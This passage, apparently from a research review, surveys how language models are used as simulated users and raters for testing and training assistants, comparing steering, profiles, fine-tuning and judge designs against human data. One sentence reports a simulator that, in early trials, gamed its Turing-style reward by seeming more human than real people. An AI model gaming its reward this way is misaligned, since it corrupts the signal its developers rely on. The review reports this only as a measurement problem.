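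Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, but their evidence comes from two pairs of models. GPT-4o was clearly better than GPT-4o-mini on only two of the six tests, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama was clearly better than a 1-billion-parameter one on only one. These results support the milder claim in their discussion that a stronger assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger GPT models were more realistic customers, but that general ability was a poor predictor of realism in other model families.

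Naous and colleagues also had UserLM-8B ask for help with 65 math and programming problems. GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 57.4 percent, compared with 74.6 percent when it also played the user. They consider the lower figure more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks, so neither figure can be checked against human results. Part of the drop may come from UserLM changing the task. It conveyed 76.7 percent of the information in the goal, compared with 84.7 percent for GPT-4o, and it added demands of its own, such as asking for a function to be named "rabbit", far more often (43.8 percent against 1.1).

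### Steering a model toward the user's role

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the assistant's habits in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent each piece of text it processes. Adding a fixed list of numbers, or vector, to the activations can change how the model behaves.

To find a vector for the user's role, Jeong and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 real conversations twice, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. They then averaged the difference in activations:

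v = (1/N) Σ [h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)]

Here h(d, user) stands for the activations at the start of the user's reflection on conversation d, and N is the number of conversations. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the effect of its topic largely cancels out. When the model plays the user, the vector is added with a strength α:

h′ = h + α·‖h‖·v/‖v‖

In the first test, the model wrote requests to an assistant, and a judging model scored them from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information. Steering with α = 0.3 raised the average score from 1.51 to 3.76, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. When the task was to get help with flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model wrote about reviewing the manual and organizing the parts, while the steered model wrote that it needed help and requested guidance.

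The second test used math tutoring, where the simulator plays a struggling student and researchers can compare it with real students.

| Share of the student's messages with | People | Unsteered | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| A misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarification question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering brought misunderstandings close to the human rate, but it made doubt and mistakes much too common and barely changed the excess of questions. In a test on 735 recorded conversations, it also raised the share in which the model predicted that the user would give up before the conversation's real end, from 48 to 67 percent. The model picked the right moment in only 4.4 percent of cases, both without steering and with this much of it, and in at most 5.9 percent with other amounts.

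The study used human ratings only to check the judging model, whose scores correlated with people's at 0.80. Nobody rated how realistic the steered simulator's conversations were. The results show that the assistant role corresponds to something measurable in the activations, but a designer can't yet use the vector to control realism. In the tutoring test, a written profile of the student worked better than steering. Average similarity to the real conversation was 3.43 out of 5 with the profile, compared with 2.73 for the strongest steering without one. Adding strong steering to a profile made the simulator less like the student.

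### Profiles of real people

A profile can only help a simulator imitate the behavior it records. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* tests profiles by giving them to a simulator and comparing the simulated conversation with the real one. Similarity averaged 3.90 out of 10 with profiles written by GPT-5.5 and 4.95 with profiles from a much smaller model trained to write them. The trained model replaced vague labels such as "goal-oriented" with behavior a simulator could copy, such as adding constraints one at a time.

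The paper also tried profiles on new tasks. A description of how someone behaved in one conversation helped the model simulate that person in another, but only modestly more than a stranger's description did. Going from no description to a stranger's made a larger difference. Profiles therefore seem to work mainly by making the model less like an assistant, and to a lesser extent by making it like a particular person.

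### Training a model to pass as human

Fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting the exact words a person wrote, although the same person might have expressed the same reaction in many ways. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a simulator to infer and describe the user's belief, goal, emotion, values, stance and way of communicating. A judging model scores each description by how well it fits the real response, and reinforcement learning favors descriptions with high scores. The simulator reasons about the user's state in these terms before it writes. On six collections of human writing, its responses scored on average 16.3 percent higher than those of the best alternative. The improvement was only 4.3 percent on conversations with AI assistants, the one collection that resembles the tests discussed here. In a separate study, 111 people wrote a reply to a Reddit post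 and compared it with replies from three simulators. They rated HumanLM's closest to their own 41.4 percent of the time, while chance would give about 33 percent.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train the simulator to be mistaken for the person. A judging model sees the person's earlier messages, their real reply and a simulated one, and gives a score s from 1 (the real reply seems more likely to be theirs) to 7 (the simulated one does). The reward is

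r = (min{s, 5} − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 removes the simulator's incentive to seem more human than the real person, a form of cheating that appeared in early trials. In a test with 360 participants, people chose the simulated chat message over the real one 57 percent of the time, and the simulated Reddit comment 50 percent of the time. With fine-tuning alone, the figure for chat was already 49 percent. Participants judged one message at a time, so the result is weak evidence of whether a simulator stays convincing, or keeps to its goal, over a whole conversation. Wang and colleagues also tried the simulator on conversations about practical tasks, but they measured only how closely it resembled people, not whether it completed the task.

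### Human-sounding simulators that lose the task

On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues found that all four of the trained simulators they tested scored lower on the User-Sim Index than GPT-4o, which scored 71.2. CoSER-8B, a model trained for role-play, scored 67.2, UserLM-8B 62.0, HumanLike-7B 59.8 and HumanLM 46.9. In tests by their own developers, however, specially trained simulators look much better than prompted models.

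| | Naous and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal given to the simulator | A short summary without details | An instruction with personal facts, constraints and conditions |
| Setting | General chat, plus math and programming | Airline and retail customer service |
| Human comparison | Messages people had sent to chatbots for their own purposes | 451 people given the same instructions |
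| What they measured | Wording, endings, keeping to the role and the goal | Style, disclosure, reactions, ratings and the assistant's success |

On τ-bench, UserLM sometimes began the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Its messages contained an average of 4.8 names, order numbers and similar identifiers, compared with 2.6 for people. In Naous and colleagues' tests, UserLM had seemed to reveal its goal gradually, but they measured this by overlap with a summary that contained no details, which can't show whether a simulator would withhold an order number.

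The training probably explains much of the difference. UserLM learned from summaries that leave the details to the model, so it learned to invent them. This produces varied chat, but an assistant can't help a τ-bench customer who invents an order number. HumanLM's low score is even weaker evidence about its method, because Zhou and colleagues tested a version trained on opinions. The trained simulators also did better on some measures. CoSER's calibration error of 0.109 was lower than DeepSeek-V3.1's 0.119, and UserLM reacted to errors more like people than GPT-4o did.

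#### Do simulated users fail where real ones fail?

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, measured human likeness and outcomes on the same tasks. They used 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which the assistant had succeeded 61 percent of the time. Their method, CUE, converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers that represents the user's behavior, then turns the list into written instructions for a general model. It can also generate new lists to simulate users who are not in the recordings.

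The table shows how far each simulator's results were from the human results when it did not imitate a particular participant. USP is another fine-tuned simulator, and RealUserSim writes profiles from real conversations.

| Simulator | Gap in success rate | Gap in the share of failures caused by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no profile | 21 points | 14 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B with CUE | 32 | 13 |
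| UserLM-8B | 39 | 54 |
| USP-8B | 47 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no profile | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with RealUserSim | 5 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with CUE | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, no profile | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with CUE | 12 | 6 |

UserLM scored highest for natural behavior among the simulators based on 8-billion-parameter models, but it predicted the success rate much less accurately than a plain prompt to a model of the same size. RealUserSim came closest to the human success rate, but largely for the wrong reasons, because the blame for its failures was distributed very differently than with human users. It could therefore mislead a developer who used it to decide what to repair.

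Kantharuban and Mueller also tested individual cases. They took the profile from one participant's finished conversation, gave the simulator the same task, and checked whether the assistant failed again and in the same way. CUE with Gemini predicted success or failure best, with an F1 score of 0.62, compared with about 0.5 for a coin flip. When the assistant caused the failure in both conversations, the best score for matching the type of failure was only 0.24. The tests were retrospective, and the profile may still contain traces of how the original conversation ended. The tests also covered only one assistant, so they don't show whether a simulator would rank several assistants correctly.

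Newer training methods aim to make simulated users sound human and stay on task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* trains its simulator, UserLM-2.0, against a second model that keeps learning to tell real conversations from simulated ones. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations for 46.2 percent of task goals, up from 14.1 percent for SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator.

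### Judging a simulator by the assistant it trains

Simulated users also serve as practice partners for assistants, which offers another way to compare them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant against different simulators and asked which copy people preferred. All the main simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

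- RPUser1 had a goal and an instruction to act as a user.
- RPUser2 also began with a real person's opening message.
- RPUser3 had a goal and a short persona, such as an impatient user.
- SFTUser learned from the human side of WildChat conversations.

Two judging models saw the user's goal and scored each practice conversation, and the assistant learned from the scores. Only the simulator differed between the copies.

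In the human study, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better reply, and continued from it.

| Comparison | Wins for the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with RPUser1 against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with SFTUser against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
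| Trained with SFTUser against trained with RPUser1 | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

So people detected no improvement from practice with RPUser1. Suh and colleagues left the assistants trained with RPUser2 and RPUser3 out of the human study, but they compared all four trained assistants on WildBench, which has 1,024 tasks from real conversations, each with a checklist. The assistant trained with RPUser1 beat the untrained one 55.4 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for RPUser2, 61.3 percent for RPUser3 and 68.4 percent for SFTUser. A real opening message or a persona therefore helped, but less than fine-tuning. SFTUser's advantage over RPUser1 was largest in creative writing and was not significant in math or coding.

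Increasing the fine-tuned simulator's size to 32 billion parameters also improved the assistant, raising its win rate against the untrained assistant to 75.0 percent. Using newer and larger models for RPUser3 made no significant difference.

#### When trained assistants meet other simulators

Suh and colleagues then had each assistant talk to simulators it hadn't practiced with. None of the assistants had practiced with SFTUser2, which was trained on later conversations with other assistants. The table shows the average scores the judging models gave, out of 100. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulators are easier to please.

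| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with RPUser1 | Trained with RPUser3 | Trained with SFTUser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPUser1 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| RPUser3 | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| SFTUser | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| SFTUser2 | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with RPUser1 would see almost no difference between the assistants trained with RPUser1 and SFTUser, although people preferred the one trained with SFTUser. Testing with the fine-tuned simulators shows a gap of about 10 points. But even with those simulators, the assistant trained with RPUser1 leads the untrained one by about 12 points, an improvement that people didn't notice. Testing with several simulators can therefore expose an assistant that has adapted to one of them, but it can't confirm that the assistant has improved for people.

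These assistants were small, and the participants all worked on writing tasks. WildBench may also favor SFTUser somewhat, since both come from WildChat, though the human study doesn't have this problem. Suh and colleagues leave τ-bench to future work. *MIMESIS* (2026) offers some evidence from eight other environments, using a 9-billion-parameter simulator trained on human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behavior. Assistants trained with this simulator did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 when tested on nine simulators new to them, and this held for all nine, but these results don't include real users.

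### Choosing by purpose

A test of a strict procedure, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an order, needs a simulator that gets the facts right and reveals them only when asked. A prompted general model that keeps track of its goal is the best choice, and a designer can use the cheapest one with an acceptable leak rate. It matters little if the simulated customer is too polite, but invented order numbers would make it hard to tell the assistant's failures from the simulator's. The same choice suits the farewell email if the test is whether the assistant asks for a shared memory.

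A designer who wants to predict how often real people will succeed should test several simulators on tasks that people have also completed, and choose the one with the lowest calibration error. The candidates should include a general model without a profile. Kantharuban and Mueller's results give no reason to expect one method to be best with every underlying model. The designer should choose the simulator using one part of the human data and measure its error on another, because its error on the data used to choose it will probably look too low.

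A model fine-tuned on human messages is the best-supported choice for training an assistant in open-ended work such as writing, because it is the only option here that led to an assistant people preferred. The case for it is weaker when tasks have exact requirements. If a simulated office worker forgets the 120-word limit and praises a 200-word email, the assistant learns to write long emails. The designer should therefore check before training begins that the simulator keeps to its goals.

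## Deciding who gives the verdict and in what form

When a simulated office worker praises a 200-word email that is too long for the worker's private goal, the error does more harm if the praise is also the verdict. A second model given that goal would detect the excess length, as would a program that counts words. The designer therefore has to decide what acts as the rater, what it may read, and what form its verdict takes.

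### Four sources of a verdict

| Source | What it works from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated user's own report | The private goal, the conversation, and any reasoning the simulator wrote along the way | Requirements it has forgotten or stopped caring about; results the assistant never showed it |
| A second model | The private goal and the finished transcript | Reactions the simulated user never put into words |
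| A state check | The final database, file or answer | How the conversation went; requirements a program can't test |
| A score counted from reactions | Complaints, corrections, thanks and early exits | Everything the simulated user didn't say |

These four sources can disagree widely about the bad conversation over Ruth's email, which ended with the simulator saying thanks for a 140-word draft that mentioned the restructuring and contained no shared memory. They might score it as follows, though the rating in the simulator's own report is invented.

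| Source | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Own report | 7 out of 10 | The assistant shortened the email and loosened the tone when asked |
| Second model | 2 of 5 requirements | The email is too long, mentions the layoffs and has no memory |
| State check | 2 of 4 requirements | The program finds a subject line and no form of the word "layoff", but it counts 140 words and can't find "Leeds" |
| Reactions | One complaint, one thank-you | The simulator objected to the first draft and not to the second |

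A 7 would be generous but not surprising, since Zhou and colleagues found that the models in their τ-bench study often rated conversations more favorably than people did. The state check is only partial, because no single email is the right answer. Its results match the second model's on two points, partly by luck. It can't test the tone, which was fine, and it misses the mention of the layoffs because "restructuring" wasn't on its list of words.

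The simulator's reactions are misleading because of the designer's rules. It could mention only two faults per draft, so when the first draft had four, it made one complaint about two of them. It also had to leave after the second failed draft, so its thanks was a polite way to end the conversation and didn't indicate approval.

The good conversation would count as a success under all four sources. They disagree mainly when the assistant fails but the user is polite, or when the assistant succeeds but is unpleasant to deal with. Even human satisfaction ratings can be a poor guide to success. In *GAUGE* (2026), conversations that people rated as satisfying failed the state check about as often as conversations in the whole sample.

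### How much reactions reveal

The course of a conversation with a real user gives a good indication of how satisfied they are. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) used about 2,100 conversations that participants had rated on a five-point scale. They built a model that was given measures such as pause length, how much the assistant repeated itself, and how far the conversation strayed from the user's stated goal, but not the words themselves. Given two conversations with different ratings, it picked the better-rated one 68.2 percent of the time. A language model given the full transcripts reached 70.0 percent, and a combination of the two reached 80.2 percent.

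The two methods made different predictions for 38.7 percent of the pairs, which is why combining them helped. The measures of the conversation's course were better for creative tasks (74.4 percent against 67.5), while the transcript reader was better for accessibility support (75.1 against 70.6).

A simulated user provides only some of this information. Its pauses depend on the speed of a server, so they can't indicate impatience. It may also complain at different times than a person would. Explicit reactions are scarce even among real users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model labeled 84.6 percent of users' follow-up messages as neutral, 14.2 percent as critical and 1.3 percent as praise. Most messages therefore contain no reaction for a designer to weight.

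### Asking the simulated user

A user's own report can include dissatisfaction that never reaches the conversation. In one of Naous and colleagues' examples, a user asks for an awk script and the assistant writes one with a different tool. The user replies without complaint that it works and asks how to run it every night. In the accompanying annotation, however, the user notices the wrong tool and rates the answer 3 out of 5. A second model that knew about awk could spot the mistake, but it would have to guess how much the user minded.

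It is hard to predict what a particular person will object to. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied personalized research reports with real users. Four model judges received the same papers, actions and highlights as the users, along with six examples, and predicted whether a user would like or dislike each output. None did better than always giving the more common answer. A simulated user would have the same problem even if it spoke in the first person, because it too is a language model working from a description. It has an advantage only when the designer has invented the goals and written them down, because then there is no real person whose taste it could get wrong.

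#### A simulated user with an emotion score

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the simulated user's feelings as the verdict. The test covers emotional support, where users may want something other than what they ask for. Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, an open goal and a hidden intention, such as wanting somebody to listen without giving advice. A model also writes rules for how each user would react to different kinds of reply.

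After each reply, the simulator first works out how its emotion has changed and then decides what to say:

⟨eₜ, hₜ⟩ = f(S, cₜ₋₁, eₜ₋₁)

Here S is the simulated user with its hidden intention, cₜ₋₁ the conversation so far, eₜ₋₁ the previous emotion score, eₜ the new one, and hₜ the written thoughts behind the change. The last emotion score is the verdict. Eighteen assistants had average final scores between 19.1 and 79.9 over 100 scenarios.

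Zhang and colleagues report that the score correlates at 0.82 with a questionnaire about the quality of a relationship and at 0.79 with ratings of empathy. But DeepSeek-V3 played the user, filled in the questionnaire and gave the ratings, so these figures mainly show that the model's outputs are consistent with each other.

The human check is more informative. Four annotators read 100 conversation excerpts with the same information the simulator had and said whether the user's emotion should rise or fall. On average, they agreed with the simulator 85.3 percent of the time and with each other 78.5 percent of the time. The simulator matched the majority opinion in 90.0 percent of cases. These results support the direction of the simulator's individual emotion changes but not their size. Small errors in size could add up over a conversation because every score starts from the previous one. The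 study did not compare final scores with people's.

The ranking of assistants seems fairly stable. When four models each played the user, their rankings of ten assistants had correlations of 0.84 to 0.94.

### Training a simulator to rate

Naous and colleagues' simulators learn to rate the assistant from examples. Before each message, the simulator fills in five fields that the assistant never sees:

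- an internal thought about whether the reply met the user's expectations
- whether the assistant followed the instructions (yes, no or partially)
- a rating from 1 to 5
- a reaction (critique, praise or neutral)
- a summary of the criticism or praise in two to five words, left empty if the reaction is neutral

Real users don't leave such records, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer them from WildChat conversations. They gave Gemini each conversation up to and including the user's next message, and had it reconstruct what the user had probably thought before writing that message. This produced 238,636 sets of fields. The researchers then trained three sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open model, to produce both the inferred fields and the user's real message.

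The researchers checked the simulator's ratings against the 909 conversations from Dou and colleagues' study, in which people had rated the assistant's performance. The simulator rated every reply in each conversation, and the researchers correlated its average rating with the person's.

| Parameters | Documents, prompted | Documents, trained | Math, prompted | Math, trained | All, prompted | All, trained |
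|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.073 | 0.273 | 0.378 | 0.440 | 0.244 | 0.384 |
| 12 billion | 0.158 | 0.330 | 0.402 | 0.412 | 0.295 | 0.401 |
| 27 billion | 0.225 | 0.342 | 0.421 | 0.390 | 0.343 | 0.383 |

Across all conversations, the trained simulators reached correlations of 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for the prompted models. Most of the gain came from document writing, where quality is more a matter of taste. None of the gains in math tutoring was statistically significant, nor was the overall gain for the largest model. A correlation of 0.40 is too low to trust the rating of any one conversation.

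People had held all of these conversations, so the simulator was rating exchanges it had taken no part in. The comparison can't show whether it would rate its own conversations as fairly. In those, it might mark the assistant down for a misunderstanding that its own vague message caused.

#### Ratings as a training reward

The same ratings can serve as the reward for training an assistant with the simulator. Naous and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant in three-turn conversations and then measured how many WildBench checklist items it satisfied.

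| Practice partner | Source of the reward | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28.8% |
| Prompted simulator | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted simulator | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Trained simulator | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Trained simulator | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

All four trained assistants improved greatly, and the differences between them are small. The clearer benefit of dropping the separate judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, is that it cut computation by more than half. The benefit to people is still unknown, because no people tried these assistants, and Suh and colleagues found that an assistant could beat its untrained version on WildBench without people preferring it.

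### Giving the verdict to a second model

A simulated user may fail to penalize a mistake in its final rating for the same reason it didn't object during the conversation. If it has lost track of the ban on mentioning the layoffs, asking it for a rating won't necessarily remind it. A second model reads the private goal afresh when it grades the conversation.

The player's ratings may also barely respond to the conversation. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users rate their own state on four scales after every reply, including one for progress toward the goal. With plain five-point scales, all four ratings stayed at their first values for the rest of the conversation in 8.2 percent of sessions with one model and 82.0 percent with another. With scales that described each point in terms of behavior and required evidence before each rating, the figure was at most 5.7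 percent. The two kinds of scale were tested on different models, so the better wording may not account for the whole difference. A designer can easily check for this problem by counting how often the ratings change.

#### SOTOPIA

The separation of player and judge goes back at least to *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), in which language models and people acted out social situations where each character had a private goal. For example, one might want to buy a chair for $80 while the other wants to sell it for $90. There was no assistant, and the model under test played one of the characters. GPT-4 then read the finished scene and scored from 0 to 10 how far that character had reached its goal. It also scored six other qualities, such as whether the character was believable and kept its secrets.

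On 200 scenes, GPT-4's goal scores correlated with the average human score at 0.71 when models played the characters and at 0.78 when people did. For characters played by models, the correlation was only 0.45 for believability and 0.22 for keeping secrets. Agreement with humans on goals is therefore weak evidence that the same judge can rate the rest of the conversation. When GPT-4 and the human raters differed, GPT-4 was more likely to give the higher score. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) later used GPT-4's ratings as a training signal and human judgments to check the results.

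#### *Enjoy Your Talk*

*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the separation to ordinary chat with 17 assistants. The simulated user has a one-sentence final intent and reports after each turn whether it has achieved it. The conversation ends after two reports of success in a row. A judge then reads the transcript and the final intent, decides whether the assistant meaningfully helped the user achieve that intent, and gives a satisfaction score from 1 to 5.

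The separation is incomplete in two respects. A simulator that is satisfied too soon affects the evidence by ending the conversation before the assistant can make a later mistake. And although the design calls for three different model families, Gemini 3.1 Pro served as the simulated user, the judge and one of the 17 assistants in the main experiment. It ranked only 11th for completed goals on the harder of two sets of personas, so there is no sign of blatant favoritism, but bias could still have raised it from a lower rank.

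Gong and colleagues had five people rate 59 turns from ten conversations on three qualities that the judge had also scored.

| Quality | Correlation with the average human rating | Judge's excess over people, out of 100 | Agreement between judge and person (κ) | Agreement between two people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.87 | 7.8 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Fit with the user's persona | 0.74 | 9.0 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
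| Humanlike conversation | 0.58 | 5.4 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The annotators could see the judge's scores while rating, which probably pulled their ratings toward those scores. Even so, they agreed with one another more than with the judge. People had not yet checked the verdict on the goal itself, so these figures don't cover it.

That verdict was also lenient. On the easier set of personas, the judge decided that 16 of the 17 assistants had helped at least 95 percent of their users. "Meaningfully helped" is an easy standard, and the careless assistant's 140-word email might well meet it.

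#### The two kinds of rater side by side

Hong and colleagues ranked seven assistants in two ways. One ranking used a model trained on real users' preferences, which compared replies from outside the conversation. The other was based on how often simulated users got their problem resolved. The two rankings correlated at 0.857, although a correlation over seven assistants is imprecise.

Claude Opus 4.8 was in the middle of the outside judge's ranking for resolved problems, but the simulated users abandoned 4.7 percent of their conversations with it, more than twice the rate for any other assistant. Abandonment was almost unrelated to resolution across the seven assistants. This is a reason to record the simulated user's exits and ratings separately even when a second model gives the verdict.

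A second model also needs to know who the user is. Hong and colleagues gave their judge 800 pairs of replies for which a real user's preference was known. With only the conversation, it chose the preferred reply 76.9 percent of the time. Adding a short profile, with facts such as the user's age group and education, raised this to 81.9 percent, close to human annotators' 82.7 percent. Accuracy improved most, from 62 to 76 percent, where the choice depended on style. The profile made no difference where the judge had to recognize the user's present state or underlying need. For the farewell email, this suggests that the judge should get the whole private goal, not only a summary, because the transcript doesn't show that the layoffs are off limits.

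### Pass or fail, checklist or scale

Suppose one assistant writes an email whose only fault is that it has 125 words, while another writes the 140-word email that mentions the restructuring and includes no memory. Both fail under a pass-or-fail verdict. A checklist gives them 80 and 40 percent and shows which requirements each one missed. But it would also give 80 percent to an email whose only fault was mentioning the layoffs, which would hurt Ruth far more than five extra words. The designer can deal with this by marking some requirements as essential, and can still derive a pass-or-fail result from the list.

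A 1-to-10 scale can reflect qualities that nobody wrote down, such as whether the email is charming, but each judge uses the numbers differently. When Gong and colleagues replaced their judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 46 conversations, the average scores for the three qualities fell by 11 to 13 points out of 100, while satisfaction with the final goal fell by only 1.8 points. Judges may agree more about concrete goals, but nearly all satisfaction scores were high to begin with, which left less room for disagreement.

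Comparing two conversations directly avoids having to define what a score of 7 means, but the judge must be able to call a tie. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), human annotators said that two conversations were about equally satisfying in 22 percent of their ratings. One model judge did so for 0.6 percent of pairs and another for 7.4 percent. Annotators agreed with the judges 59.0 percent of the time and with each other 47.4 percent of the time. When both judges picked the same winner and the annotator also picked a winner, the annotator agreed with them 83.2 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two conversations changed 9.3 percent of verdicts, so they ran every comparison both ways. A designer could count a pair as a tie whenever the two orders or the two judges disagree.

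For a task with written requirements, the best default is a checklist scored by a second model, with programs checking whatever they can, such as the word count. A rating scale makes more sense for emotional support, because no list of requirements could capture whether someone felt understood.

### One verdict at the end or one per turn

A rating after every turn shows where a conversation went wrong, but averaging these ratings can lower the score of an assistant that asks questions. Suppose a simulated office worker gives 3 out of 5 to a reply that only asks about shared memories, and 5 to the email draft that follows. An assistant that guesses instead and gets 4 for each of two drafts has the same average of 4, although its final email is worse. If the test is about getting the right email, the verdict should depend on the final draft.

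The average also depends on how long the conversation lasts. In *Enjoy Your Talk*, 16 of the 17 assistants got lower empathy scores in the first two turns than later, so an assistant that finished quickly would have a larger share of low-scoring turns. Part of this pattern comes from the judge, which scored early turns 3.6 points higher than people did and late turns 10.0 points higher.

A final verdict has the opposite weakness, since it can hide what happened earlier in the conversation. One assistant in the same study, Seed 2.0 Lite, correctly identified the user's underlying need in only 7.7 percent of turns on the harder set of personas, yet the judge decided that 88.6 percent of those users had reached their goal. Per-turn scores are therefore more useful for finding what to fix than for deciding whether the assistant passed.

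### Facts the user could not know

Suppose an assistant tells a customer that a refund has gone through, but the database shows no refund. The customer leaves satisfied, while a rater that can see the database fails the assistant. Both verdicts are correct because they measure different things. A rater meant to predict satisfaction should have only the information the user had, while a rater judging whether the assistant did its job should have all the available information.

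Naous and colleagues chose to grade from the user's point of view. Their instructions limit the simulated user's thoughts to what a person could notice at a glance, such as the format, the length, or a part of the request that the assistant ignored. They exclude factual checks that ordinary users couldn't carry out. This makes the ratings more realistic, but an assistant trained on them gets no more reward for a correct answer than for a wrong one that looks just as good.

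The same problem can arise when a second model estimates how the user felt at each turn. If the model has the whole transcript, a promise the assistant breaks on the sixth turn can affect its estimate for the second. For each estimate, it should be given only the conversation up to the turn in question.

For the farewell email, the office worker can check all five requirements by reading the draft, so whether the user was content and whether the help was good are nearly the same question. In phone repair or medical advice, the user can't check the help this way, so the designer needs a separate verdict on each question.

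## Comparing verdicts with human judgments

A designer who has chosen a rater can compare its verdicts with human ratings in two ways. Suppose 50 office workers each write a goodbye email with an assistant and then rate the assistant. In a rater test, the rater rates the same 50 conversations. In a full test, simulated users hold new conversations with the same assistants, and the designer compares the rater's scores for these with the office workers' ratings.

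| Test | Conversations the rater scores | What can lower the agreement, besides people's own inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Rater test | The ones people had | The rater's judgment |
| Full test | New ones with simulated users | The rater's judgment, the simulated users' behavior, and luck in how each conversation went |

A good result on a rater test doesn't show that the whole simulation works. A rater could agree perfectly with people about their own conversations and still give misleading scores to simulated ones, for example because the simulated user told the assistant everything at the start. The correlations of about 0.4 that Naous and colleagues reported for their trained simulators come from a rater test.

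### SimulatorArena

Dou and colleagues ran both tests with 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. Each participant chose a math problem to be tutored on or a document to write, such as a letter or a blog post, and afterward rated the interaction from 1 to 10. The analysis covers 427 tutoring conversations and 459 about documents.

For each task, they sorted the conversations into 27 groups, one for each combination of an assistant with a difficulty level or document type, and compared the human and automatic ratings group by group. GPT-4o both simulated the user and produced the automatic ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how closely the human and automatic rankings of the groups agree. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

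| | Math tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Rater test | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Full test, simulated user without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Full test, simulated user with a profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Replacing people with simulated users lowered agreement with human judgments in both tutoring and document writing. Giving the simulated user a profile of the real person recovered about three-quarters of the loss in tutoring and a little under half in document writing. The best tutoring profile described only how the student interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification. The best document-writing profile also covered the person's background, their preferences for the document and their writing style.

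The most humanlike simulator was not the best one for evaluation. One version of the simulated student was especially hard for a judging model to tell from a person, but its ratings had a correlation of only 0.63 with human ratings.

#### Profiles taken from the conversations they predict

The figures for profiles are probably too high. Dou and colleagues tried several kinds and reported the best for each task, which favors whichever kind happened to fit these conversations. In tutoring, the fullest profile reached only 0.65. In document writing, a simulated user with no profile except a range for the length of its messages reached 0.71. Much of the benefit may therefore come from message length. Without that range, the simulated user's messages averaged 124 words, compared with 33 for people.

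A more serious problem is that GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation whose rating the simulation had to predict. The profiles cover how confident the person seemed and how they expressed frustration or enthusiasm. If a bad tutor left a student annoyed, the profile describes an annoyed student, and the simulation predicts a low rating partly because the profile reflects the student's reaction to that tutor.

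A designer testing a new assistant has no such conversation to take a profile from. A fairer check would take the profile from one of a person's conversations and predict that person's ratings of the others. The data would allow this, since participants held more than eight conversations each on average.

#### How often two people disagree

Some participants happened to use the same assistant for the same problem or topic, which shows how much one person's rating reveals about another's.

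| | Math tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people | 34 | 186 |
| Gave different ratings | 85.3% | 78.5% |
| Differed by more than one point | 55.9% | 41.9% |

In 35.3 percent of the tutoring pairs, one person reached the correct answer and the other didn't. A simulation that matched one of them would have been wrong about the other. Low agreement on single conversations therefore comes partly from comparing the simulation with just one person.

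#### Single conversations, groups and assistants

Agreement with human judgments depends heavily on whether the comparison uses single conversations, groups or whole assistants. All values in this table come from the full test.

| Agreement level | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
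| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

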